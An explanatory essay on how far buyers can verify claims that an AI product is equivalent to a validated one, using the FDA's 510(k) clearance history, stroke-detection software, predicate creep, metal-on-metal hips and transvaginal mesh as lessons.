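# Can Buyers Check That an AI Product Matches a Validated One? Lessons from Medical Device Clearance

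## What an equivalence claim says and who relies on it

An equivalence claim is a statement that a product is the same as one already validated, or that it performs as well and as safely. A validated product has been tested for a stated use, with results that someone other than the seller accepts. A successful equivalence claim saves time and money on testing by letting the seller of a new product rely on evidence from the earlier one. In artificial intelligence, for example, a cloud service may advertise a model under the name used in a published test, or a start-up may offer a cheaper tool that "matches" the market leader. Since 1976, American law has let medical devices onto the market by comparison with earlier devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs that system, and its half century of clearances and recalls is an unusually long record of how reliable such claims are.

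### What a hospital could find out for itself

A hospital might use Viz LVO, software that reads CT images of the brain's arteries and alerts a specialist when it suspects a large vessel occlusion (LVO), the blockage of a major artery. A salesperson for Brainomix 360 Triage LVO, a rival product that does the same job, might then tell the hospital that it "matches" Viz LVO. This sales pitch is invented, but both products are real, and the FDA cleared the Brainomix tool as equivalent to Viz LVO. How much of the salesperson's claim could the hospital check?

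The file that the FDA (2024) published on the Brainomix tool includes the company's own test on 308 scans from 14 American hospitals and clinics, which neuroradiologists had also read. The software flagged 126 of the 140 scans with a blockage, a sensitivity of 90%, and did not flag 156 of the 168 without one, a specificity of 92.9%. The goal was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% on both measures. The tool met it, with lower ends of 84.2% for sensitivity and 88.0% for specificity.

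But this test compared the software with the neuroradiologists' readings and a fixed goal, not with Viz LVO on the same scans, so a tool could pass it and still miss more strokes than the product it supposedly matches. The hospital would also have to check which patients and scanners the scans came from. Only ten of the patients with a blockage also had stenosis, a narrowing of the artery, and the software caught the blockage in seven of them. Just four of the 308 scans came from Canon or Toshiba machines, so a hospital with Toshiba scanners learns very little about how the software would perform on its own scans.

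Brainomix also enriched the sample so that about half the scans showed a blockage. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in ten scans at the hospital does. The same error rates would then give 90 correct alerts and about 64 false ones per 1,000 scans. About 42% of alerts would be false, compared with 9% in the test, even though the software was the same.

Checking the older product's clearance doesn't help much. Viz LVO was also cleared by comparison, with the same company's earlier tool, ContaCT. That filing concerned a change in the tool's approved uses and, according to the copy kept by the consultancy Innolitics, included no performance data.

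The public record also contains mistakes. In June 2024, the FDA sent Brainomix a letter correcting an earlier one, in which it had wrongly stated that the clearance included a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A PCCP lists future changes that the agency authorizes in advance, with the tests each must pass. Brainomix had never submitted one. The corrected letter gives April 21, 2023 as the clearance date, four months before the date it gives for the FDA's receipt of the application.

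The file also contains only part of what the FDA saw, since the agency's public summaries omit most of the information in the applications, as Carey noted in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. If the hospital looked for evidence that patients do better when doctors use the tool, it would probably find none. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device on the American market up to December 2025. He linked 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

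### Four claims behind one word

The stroke tool runs on a server inside the hospital's network, though it sends alerts through the company's cloud. Much of what AI companies sell never runs on the buyer's premises. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are general AI models on which other companies build products. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so customers see a model name, the answers and a bill. Customers use the model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format in which one program sends requests to another. The network address that receives the requests is called the endpoint.

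In that setting "it's the same as the validated one" can mean at least four things, and sellers tend to run them together.

The narrowest equivalence claim is an identity claim, which is that an endpoint runs the model it is said to run. A checker can test whether the answers come from the named weights with the expected settings by inspecting the operator's systems or by statistically comparing the answers with those of a trusted copy.

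Often the seller acknowledges that the product has changed but says it derives from a validated one. It may be an update, a fine-tuned version (trained further on specialized data), or a compressed version that needs less computing power. The evidence for such a derivation claim comes from rerunning the original validation on the changed version and checking, case by case, what the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Medical device regulation has a formal version of this process. When the FDA (2026) cleared Rapid VO, another stroke tool, in July, it also authorized the maker, iSchemaView, to retrain the algorithm for new scanner models without a new application. The tool's results on 282 scans, broken down by subgroup, are the baseline for judging each later version.

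A component claim is that a product is "built on" a validated model. The validation covers the model, but the finished product adds its own instructions, data sources and filters. Any of these can change what the model does, so only a test of the whole product in its intended use can show whether the validated performance carries over. In January 2026 the FDA cleared a tool from the company Aidoc that triages CT scans of the body (FDA, 2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, describes it as a foundation-model product. The clearance covers only Aidoc's tool for its stated use, so another company that built on the same model could not rely on it.

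The salesperson at the hospital was making a performance claim, that a rival product does as well as the validated one. Such a claim can be true even if the two products work entirely differently inside. To settle it, testers run both products on the same cases, using a margin (the largest loss of performance the buyer will accept) that they set beforehand.

Evidence for one of these claims provides very little support for the others. An endpoint can run exactly the advertised model while the product around it gives bad advice, and a rival product can outperform the validated tool without sharing any of its code. A buyer who hears "same model" and concludes "same results" has mistaken an identity claim for a performance claim, and vendors have little incentive to correct the mistake.

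Buyers rely on the claim, as do the clinicians who use the tool and their patients, who will never see the file. The FDA relies on it too, since it bases its decision on the information the maker submits. Later manufacturers rely on the result, because a device that the FDA has cleared can serve as the point of comparison for the next one. So do health systems abroad. Lunde points out that American clearance is often a gateway to sales worldwide, including in low- and middle-income countries where nobody has tested the tool on local patients.

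### The device system in outline

Congress set up the present system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and the class largely determines what a maker must do before selling a device.

Most Class II devices need a premarket notification, or 510(k). The maker names a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market, and the FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it, a legal test with its own rules about what counts as the same. If so, the FDA clears the device for sale. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval (PMA) instead, for which the maker must show with clinical evidence that the device is itself safe and effective. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take the De Novo route and then serve as a predicate for later devices.

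Almost all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which relies on comparison with an existing device. In a law review article, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) put the share at 96 percent of more than 1,200 devices. Lee and Youn, in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations through the end of 2025, of which 1,376 were 510(k) clearances. The FDA's list of September 4, 2026 has 1,614 entries. According to IntuitionLabs, 1,553 of them (96.2 percent) have a 510(k) number, 40 a De Novo number and 21 a PMA number. The totals are approximate, because the FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms and warns that it is not comprehensive. An updated product that is cleared again also counts twice.

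A buyer who sees "510(k)-cleared" on a brochure learns which route the product took, but not how much testing came with it. Kim describes the route as designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing. That is about right for the Viz LVO filing, which contained no performance data, but too strong for the Brainomix tool, which Brainomix tested on 308 scans to meet the FDA's special rules for this type of triage software.

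When a device already in use proves defective or doesn't comply with the rules, the maker usually recalls it. A recall may involve hospitals returning the device, a software fix or a new warning on the label. The FDA grades recalls in three classes. In a Class I recall, there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. Class II is for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or where serious harm is a remote possibility, and Class III is for products unlikely to cause any harm. This numbering runs opposite to that of the device risk classes, so a low-risk Class I device can be the subject of a Class I recall, the most serious kind. Drawing on the American trade press, the Taiwanese journalist 康 (2026) reported in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* that there were more than 1,100 device recalls in the United States in 2025, 145 of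 them Class I. Those figures cover all devices, with or without AI.

### Where the analogy with devices is weak

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A maker who wants to change it generally has to go back to the FDA, though a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) allows some planned changes to be authorized in advance. A company that hosts a model is not held to that expectation. It can change the weights, hidden instructions or filters without changing the endpoint's name, so the system a hospital's committee tested in March may not be the one the hospital is using in April.

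The other difficulty is that outputs can vary. The Brainomix algorithm does not keep learning after installation, so it should give the same result for the same scan next week. A language model in its usual settings picks each word partly by chance, so identical requests can get different answers. A claim that two language models are "the same" is therefore about how often they give particular answers over many requests. A single answer, good or bad, doesn't prove whether the seller has switched models.

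The FDA's experience with AI is also rather narrow, since radiology tools make up most of its list of authorized AI devices. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* found no authorized device that used generative AI as of September 2026, so it is not yet known how a chatbot would fare as a predicate. The Congressional Research Service reports that a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI received a "breakthrough" designation in March, which gives a product priority in review but not permission to be sold. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess such products before and after sale.

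Kim goes further and calls the arrangement a category error. He argues that the 1976 law was written for physical things, whereas a machine-learned model is a set of statistical relationships. He compares treating software as a device to classifying methods of peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. This argument has some force on the question of which office should regulate medical AI, but it is a weaker objection to using device history as a warning. One of Kim's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed patients in the 1980s after its makers reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. That was roughly a component claim, and it failed for reasons unrelated to whether software is a physical thing.

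Most of the differences favor the device buyer, who has a fairly stable product, a public file and a regulator who has read more than that file. The buyer of a hosted model usually has none of these. There is therefore little reason to expect comparison to work better for hosted AI where it has failed for devices, and it may well fail for hosted AI even where it has worked for devices.

Even if a product does not change, its original test proves less than buyers tend to assume. ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced on December 3 that the FDA had hired it to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data, and ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory. According to 康's report, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that a device with excellent results before sale may behave quite differently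 with other patients and workflows. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he advised buyers to decide how they will detect a failure and who has the authority to take the device offline.

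## How a device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one

A new medical device is in Class III by default and needs premarket approval (PMA). Most makers whose devices need a review move them out of that class by showing that each one is substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called a predicate. If the FDA agrees, it puts the new device in the predicate's risk class, under the same rules, and the maker may sell it.

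In 1990 Congress wrote the test for equivalence into law, largely copying the FDA's existing practice. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technology or, if its materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, meet two conditions. The 510(k) applicant must submit data showing that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market, and the new technology must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".

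### The steps of a review

Reviewers apply the test by following a flowchart in the FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014). The FDA's later draft guidance did not change the test. Reviewers first check that the maker has picked a valid predicate. Besides a De Novo device, this can be a device that was on sale before the 1976 law and does not need a PMA, a device of a type that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or a device that the FDA has already cleared as equivalent to another. A device cannot be a predicate if the FDA has taken it off the market on its own initiative or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. Manufacturers start almost all recalls themselves, as Shapiro noted in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), so an ordinary recall does not disqualify a predicate.

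Reviewers then compare what the two devices are for, using the maker's proposed labeling. The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which name the disease and the patients. The indications may differ as long as the intended use is the same. A plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone and a plate for fractures at the ends have the same intended use, because both hold broken long bones together.

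The FDA treats a new indication as a new intended use when the predicate's review doesn't cover it. Suppose the predicate is a surgical device for destroying heart tissue, and a maker wants to sell a similar one as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The predicate's review assessed whether the device could destroy tissue safely and effectively, but showing that destroying it in a particular maze-like pattern corrects the heartbeat takes a clinical study. The FDA therefore considers the treatment a new intended use. It also closely examines changes from diagnosis to screening, from adults to children and from hospital to home.

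The FDA largely decides how broadly to describe a device's use. Cytori Therapeutics compared its devices for extracting stem cells from fat with devices that collected cells from blood and bone marrow, and described the shared purpose as getting cells out of tissue. The FDA included the kind of tissue in its description, found that the uses differed, and refused clearance. According to Shapiro, the appeals court required only that the agency's choice be reasonable and reasonably explained.

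A broad description can also let a device through. In *Left to Their Own Devices*, Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010) of the consumer group Public Citizen describe the case of the Menaflex collagen scaffold. Its maker, ReGen, designed it to replace damaged meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee, and ran a two-year randomized trial to support a PMA application. The trial found no benefit on any of its three main clinical measures. ReGen then applied for a 510(k), arguing that the scaffold was a surgical mesh, like those used to repair hernias. An FDA reviewer pointed out that none of the meshes ReGen listed went into a weight-bearing joint. The FDA turned ReGen down twice, then cleared the device in December 2008. In a report the following year, the agency criticized its own conduct, including giving in to pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress.

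After the intended use, reviewers compare the technological features. If these are the same, the FDA can clear the device at that point. If they differ, reviewers ask whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, by which the FDA means questions that did not apply to the predicate and that matter significantly for the new device.

One FDA example concerns indicators that check whether a sterilizer has worked. The earlier indicator contains natural bacterial spores and changes color or glows if some of them survive. The new one contains genetically engineered bacteria, which glow because of an enzyme encoded on a plasmid, a small piece of added DNA. Bacteria with too little of the plasmid could survive without glowing, so a load could appear sterile when it was not. That risk does not arise with natural spores, so the FDA would refuse the comparison. It would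 also refuse to compare an electrical tool for dissecting embryos with a mechanical one, because only the electrical tool might damage the embryo with heat.

A knee implant with a new coating, on the other hand, passes this step. Reviewers need to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed in the bone, just as they did with the old coating. The answers may well differ, and testing determines whether they do. A device can therefore work quite differently from its predicate and still be eligible, if the same things could go wrong with both. The FDA says it rarely refuses a device at this step.

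Finally, reviewers decide whether the maker's test methods are acceptable and whether the results show equivalence. The law requires the FDA to request only the minimum information it needs. Reviewers start with the device's description, which is rarely enough alone. They then consider laboratory tests, then animal studies, and ask for clinical data only if the other evidence is insufficient. In 2014 the FDA's main device office was requesting clinical data in fewer than 10% of its 510(k)s. That figure excludes radiology, which had a separate office and now accounts for most AI devices. For software, the FDA says that a change in how a program analyzes a patient's anatomy or physiology may require tests on patients.

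In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants to sell a new blood glucose meter. It measures the new meter's errors against a precise laboratory instrument, and reviewers compare those errors with the predicate's, measured against the same kind of instrument. Brainomix's test of its stroke tool used a fixed goal and did not include this kind of comparison with the predicate.

If a 510(k) is refused because the intended use is new or the technology raises different questions, the device stays in Class III and needs a PMA or a De Novo request. If it is refused only because the maker hasn't supplied enough evidence, the maker can apply again with more, and Shapiro says that going through the process more than once is not unusual. Even so, the 510(k) route is much faster than a PMA. Hines and colleagues give average review times for 2006 of 54 days for a 510(k) and 283 for a PMA.

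### Why one predicate must cover both use and technology

A maker may cite several predicates. The FDA gives the example of a dialysis catheter whose outer part resembles one earlier catheter and whose tip resembles another. This is acceptable because both earlier catheters have the same intended use as the new one. A monitor that combines several measurements can also cite a predicate for each, as long as the measurements do not interfere with one another.

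The FDA does not accept a split predicate, where the maker cites one device for the intended use and another, with a different intended use, for the technology. Suppose a company adapts an algorithm from a cleared bone-density tool to look for strokes. It might cite an existing stroke tool to show that the purpose is established and the bone-density tool to show that the technology is. Both claims could be true, but there would still be no evidence that this algorithm finds strokes, because neither earlier review covered that combination of technology and purpose.

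The maker of a coated knee implant needs another knee implant as its predicate, even if a hip implant with the same coating is already on the market. It can use the hip implant only to support its test methods, by arguing that the way the earlier company measured the coating's strength and safety also suits a knee.

Sellers of AI products face no such rule in their advertising. A start-up can say that its medical assistant does the same job as a validated one and runs on a model that did well in published tests. This is a split predicate, and a buyer has the same reason as the FDA to reject it, because neither claim is evidence of how well that model does that job.

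### What the comparison leaves unproved

The first predicates were devices already on sale. Hines and colleagues put the number of types on the market in 1976 at more than 1,700. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that, until then, the FDA had generally not reviewed devices before they went on sale. Congress could not take the old devices away from hospitals while the agency caught up, so it let them stay on the market. It also did not want their makers to have a monopoly, so it let competitors sell substantially equivalent devices. A company could therefore get clearance by matching a device that nobody had shown to work.

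Congress meant this as a temporary arrangement for high-risk devices, until the FDA either required PMAs for them or moved them to a lower class. But classifying the existing types alone took 14 years. Hines and colleagues followed 135 high-risk types from before 1976 that the FDA had listed in 1994. Congress had given the agency until December 1996 to deal with them, and by then it had finished 38%. In 2010, 22 types remained, and all of them could serve as predicates in the meantime. Certain pacemakers and pacemaker leads (the wires that carry the signal to the heart) were among the high-risk devices still going through the 510(k) process.

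The U.S. Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) also concerned a pacemaker lead. The FDA had cleared Medtronic's Model 4011 lead in November 1982, less than two months after the company applied, as equivalent to devices from before the 1976 law. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. When she sued in Florida, Medtronic argued that the federal clearance barred state-law claims about the design.

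The justices disagreed. They quoted the lower court's remark that "[t]he 510(k) process is focused on equivalence, not safety", and noted that the FDA had never formally reviewed the design for safety or efficacy. In its clearance letter, the FDA had told Medtronic that the letter did not amount to official approval and that suggesting otherwise would be misleading. The justices also noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a PMA and 20 hours reviewing a 510(k).

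The distinction has legal consequences. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a PMA does block state-law claims that a device is unsafe or ineffective. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that the justices had quoted in *Lohr*, later wrote that the FDA considers only whether the new device is equivalent to its predicate, "regardless of how unsafe or ineffective the grandfathered device happens to be".

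In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent nonprofit that advises on health policy, reached a similar conclusion after the FDA asked it whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation as well as it could. In a passage that Shapiro quotes, its committee said that the process, with some exceptions, was not meant to judge whether devices are safe and effective. The committee thought that no reform could change this as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The Institute therefore advised the FDA to gather the information it needed to design a replacement that would cover devices both before and after they go on sale.

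The advice was not adopted. *IOM's proposal to scrap the 510(k) is kaput* (McCarty, August 2011) reported that industry rejected it. Jeffrey Shuren, head of the FDA's device center, said the process "should not be eliminated", though he was open to proposals for improving it.

### The case for comparing

Shapiro, a lawyer at a Washington firm, thinks the Institute was criticizing a process that no longer existed. The FDA cleared Lohr's lead eight years before Congress defined substantial equivalence and confirmed that the agency could demand clinical data. The 20-hour figure comes from testimony in 1987, and Shapiro calls it mythical. An early application could be a short description of the two devices. By 2014 it was not uncommon for one to run to thousands of pages of test data, and the FDA had a 25-page checklist that an application had to satisfy before the review began.

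He also argues that comparing devices is a sensible way to decide what to test. Engineers can usually examine a moderate-risk device one property at a time, such as its sterility, electrical safety or mechanical strength. If the new device differs from the old one in a single feature, testing should focus on that feature. A PMA review wastes what the FDA already knows, because the agency needs an earlier applicant's written permission to use its data. A PMA review also has no ready benchmark, so the company and the reviewers can spend much of their time agreeing on what result would be good enough.

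Comparison makes decisions more predictable too. Shapiro likens clearances to precedents in common law, because a company can study earlier ones to work out what evidence the FDA will want. Predicates, like precedents, tend to fall out of use as they age. In a sample of 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014, he found that half of the predicates were less than about four and a half years old. A company that chose a predicate from the 1970s would usually need more data to account for all the differences.

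The FDA can also respond to problems that appear after clearance. Reviewers ask new applicants for data on faults that have turned up in similar devices, and in 2014 the agency proposed moving a type of pelvic surgical mesh into Class III. Serious recalls are few compared with the thousands of devices the FDA clears each year, and the Institute said it saw no public-health crisis. The FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 PMAs in fiscal year 2013, and it is hard to see how it could have put even a small fraction of the cleared devices through a full PMA review.

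Much of this is convincing, at least for products that engineers can test piece by piece, and the 20-hour figure does not describe today's reviews. But clearance still depends on the predicate under the 1990 law, because "as safe and effective as a legally marketed device" is a comparison. The FDA says that it relies in part on its earlier finding that the predicate was safe and effective. If the predicate also came through a 510(k), that finding relied in part on a still earlier one, and small differences can add up from one clearance to the next. For many devices, the chain of predicates ends with the classification of a whole device type in the 1980s. Shapiro himself writes that expert panels generally made those classifications without considering specific devices in detail.

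The low number of recalls is also weaker evidence than it seems, because recalls are good at revealing devices that injure people, but a device that does nothing can stay in use for years. Hines and colleagues say that problems with effectiveness are harder to see once a device is on sale, partly because companies rarely run trials at that stage. There was strong evidence that Menaflex did not help patients, for example, only because ReGen had started on the PMA route and run a proper trial. If the company had called its scaffold a mesh from the start, the comparison would probably have rested on laboratory measurements such as how well it held a stitch.

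### AI devices as a present-day test

Shapiro's defense is harder to apply to AI devices. He can point to decades of clinical use for the types of device that were on the market in 1976, but most AI tools have no such history. Algorithms are also hard to test piece by piece, because a change to the training data can alter results for some patients and not others, and checking the parts separately won't show which patients are affected.

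Lunde and colleagues counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had let onto the market and found a study of patient outcomes for three of them. They collected trial registrations from the FDA's public summaries, checked them by hand and then looked for published papers. Of the 34 devices with a registered trial, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine reported results for any subgroup of patients. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

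These numbers are a minimum. The researchers could not open every FDA summary and did not systematically search for unregistered studies, and companies may hold unpublished test results. The analysis has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI devices are worse than others. A small minority of the 1,357 devices came through a PMA or the De Novo route.

Not every device needs an outcome trial. If a program measures the angle of a bone, a hospital may only need to know that the measurement is right. But a stroke alert benefits patients only if it gets them treated sooner, which depends on the staff and the hospital as well as the software. A tool could match its predicate's accuracy exactly and still make no difference to patients. If nobody has tested whether the predicate helps patients, matching its accuracy doesn't show whether the new tool does.

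An equivalence claim can give no more assurance than there was for the reference product. If a trial has shown that the reference helps patients, a careful comparison gives some reason to expect the same of the new product, less whatever margin the testers allowed. If the reference was simply on sale, without such evidence, matching it shows only that the new product is probably no worse than one whose value is unknown. The company's own 308 scans, despite their gaps, are therefore more useful to the hospital considering the Brainomix tool than the statement that the tool is equivalent to Viz LVO.

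## How small differences add up over successive comparisons

The predicate for the Brainomix stroke tool was Viz LVO, and the predicate for Viz LVO was ContaCT, but nobody had to compare the Brainomix tool with ContaCT. As such a chain grows, the last device may differ greatly from the first, even if each is similar to the one before it. Critics of the 510(k) process call this predicate creep. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) describe it as a cycle in which each new device differs a little from its predicate, for example in its materials, power source or the body part it treats, and then becomes a predicate itself.

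### The arithmetic

Suppose a validated tool catches 90 of every 100 strokes, and a rival may be up to 2 points worse and still count as equivalent. The first rival can catch as few as 88. If the next rival is compared with that one, it can catch as few as 86, and the fifth rival in the chain can catch as few as 80. All five pass their tests, but the fifth can miss 20 strokes in 100, twice as many as the original. If each had been compared with the original instead, none could have fallen below 88. With a margin of *m* points, the total loss can reach *n* × *m* after a chain of *n* comparisons, but it cannot exceed *m* if every product is compared with the original.

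These figures are the most the rule permits, and a well-run test makes them hard to reach. In a non-inferiority test, the tester must show that the loss is smaller than the margin even after allowing for sampling error. A product that is exactly 2 points worse has only about a 1-in-20 chance of passing at the 5% level, and the chance of five such products all passing is about 3 in 10 million. But with enough test cases, a product that is 1 point worse will usually pass, and five of those in a row add up to a 5-point loss. Gains elsewhere in the chain may cancel the losses, but not if every maker is under the same pressure to produce something cheaper or simpler.

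Drug researchers call this biocreep. It can happen when they test each new drug against the last one that passed. Makers of generic and biosimilar drugs avoid this risk by always comparing with the same original product. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulations, a manufacturer keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic tool, and an automatic rule approves an update only if it is better than its reference on sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

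In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update looks like a reasonable trade on its own, but after two of them both measures are 1.25 points lower. When the approval rule compared each update with the version then in use, it approved about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 79% to about 72%. When it compared each update with the original, it approved only about one, and both measures ended at about 78%.

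Another simulation showed a weakness in always comparing updates with the original tool. The original scored about 70%, and the updates improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. Once the tool had improved, an update could lose much of the gain and still pass a comparison with the original. The tool ended at about 75% under this rule, rather than the 80% it reached when each update was compared with the version in use. The policy that did well in both simulations was to compare each update with every version approved so far.

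However, that policy was slower to approve updates that were large improvements, so the tool's average accuracy over the period was about 75% instead of 77%. The main simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models change over time, the strict policy did slightly worse than never updating. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

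### Metal-on-metal hips

Real devices also drift in ways that a single score doesn't capture, and artificial hips are the best-known example. In an artificial hip, a ball attached to the thigh bone turns in a cup fixed to the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, both surfaces are metal, usually a cobalt-chromium alloy.

In August 2005 the FDA cleared a hip system of this kind called the ASR. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) lists as predicates the company's own Pinnacle metal liners, a metal hip from Wright Medical and some adapter sleeves. The summary bases its claim of equivalence on similar design, materials and intended use, and cites no tests. The ASR cup was a single piece with no separate liner, and its balls measured 39 to 55 mm across.

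DePuy then cited the ASR as a predicate for the next version, which the FDA cleared in January 2008, according to Innolitics' *DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Cup System*. Both versions were among the seven predicates for the ASR XL, which had balls of 57 to 63 mm. According to the filing in Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*, DePuy told the FDA that the modification was "simply being made to add additional cup sizes". It supplied no clinical data. The FDA cleared the XL in July 2008, less than three months after receiving the application.

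Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the XL's ancestors through the FDA's files and found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 different cup components. According to their account, quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the chain led back to three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who had them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

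DePuy had precedents for the XL's surface and metal-on-metal joint, and a rough one for its large ball, but no earlier device had combined all three. The researchers called this a split predicate. The FDA's 2014 rule would probably not have stopped it, because all the predicates were hips with the same intended use.

DePuy's filings do not compare how much metal wears off the joint in a patient, or how often patients need revision, which is surgery to repair or replace the implant. The summary of a Biomet metal-on-metal hip that the FDA cleared in December 2004 also lacks these comparisons, listing "None provided" for both clinical and non-clinical testing.

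The evidence came from national registries, which record hip operations and their results. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007, although Ardaugh and colleagues date its first report on this hip to September 2008, two months after the XL's clearance. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year revision rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had withdrawn the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. The FDA classified the recall as Class 2, the middle of its three classes (*Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR XL Acetabular Cup System*, 2011).

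By then about 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. That figure includes the resurfacing version, which caps the thigh bone instead of replacing its head. In some patients, implants came loose or tissue around the joint became inflamed and formed growths, and cobalt and chromium built up in the body.

Using the oldest device in the chain as a fixed reference would not have prevented this, because surgeons had good reason to avoid that device, the McKee-Farrar hip. The useful comparison was with the ordinary hips that patients would otherwise have received. In the Australian registry, that comparison showed a higher revision rate for the ASR after nine months. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have found this before the device went on sale.

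In 2016 the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips and ordered makers to stop selling them until they had it (FDA, *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*). The FDA's general guide to hip implants lists no metal-on-metal total hips on the American market.

### Transvaginal mesh

In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, uterus or bowel drops and presses against the wall of the vagina. Surgeons can repair the wall with the patient's own tissue, but the prolapse came back in up to 30% of patients, according to *Management of Mesh Complications after SUI and POP Repair*. From the 1990s, surgeons reinforced the repair with synthetic mesh inserted through the vagina.

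The chain of predicates began with Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. Mersilene was the predicate for the ProteGen sling, a treatment for urinary incontinence, and the clearance of later prolapse meshes can be traced back to ProteGen. Each step can be defended as a comparison between two surgical meshes. Over the whole chain, though, the use of mesh moved from the abdominal wall to the vaginal wall without a supporting clinical trial.

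Laboratory tests did not fill the gap. In 1999 the FDA advised makers of new meshes to report tensile and burst strength, but did not ask how the meshes held up under repeated loading. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* adds that little was known at the time about the mechanics of the pelvic floor, so nobody could say what properties a good mesh should have. A maker could show that its mesh matched the predicate on both kinds of strength and still learn almost nothing about how it would behave in living tissue over several years.

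ProteGen's maker took it off the market after a rise in complications. In 10% of cases, the mesh wore through the vaginal wall, a complication called erosion. But the clearances based on ProteGen stood, as *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* describes. In 2008 the FDA issued a warning about mesh after receiving more than 1,000 reports of serious side effects.

Later trials found that mesh had benefits as well as harms. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* describes a trial of 389 women treated with either mesh or a repair using their own tissue. After a year, the treatment had succeeded in 61% of the mesh group and 35% of the others, but the mesh group had more bladder perforations and bleeding. A 2016 review by Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, found that women with mesh had fewer repeat operations for prolapse but more for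 pelvic floor problems overall, mainly because 8% needed surgery for exposed mesh. *Post-Hysterectomy Vaginal Vault Prolapse* gives estimates of 4% to 40% for how often exposure or erosion occurs.

So mesh could have passed a comparison of how well the repair held, even against the best existing operation, but such a comparison would have missed the complications that harmed patients. Choosing what to measure mattered as much as choosing the reference. The FDA moved these devices into Class III in 2016 and, as the BMJ reported, in April 2019 ordered makers to stop selling them for prolapse.

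### Chains of AI devices

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the chains of predicates behind AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one generation to the next. The researchers considered this a safety concern, though they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI.

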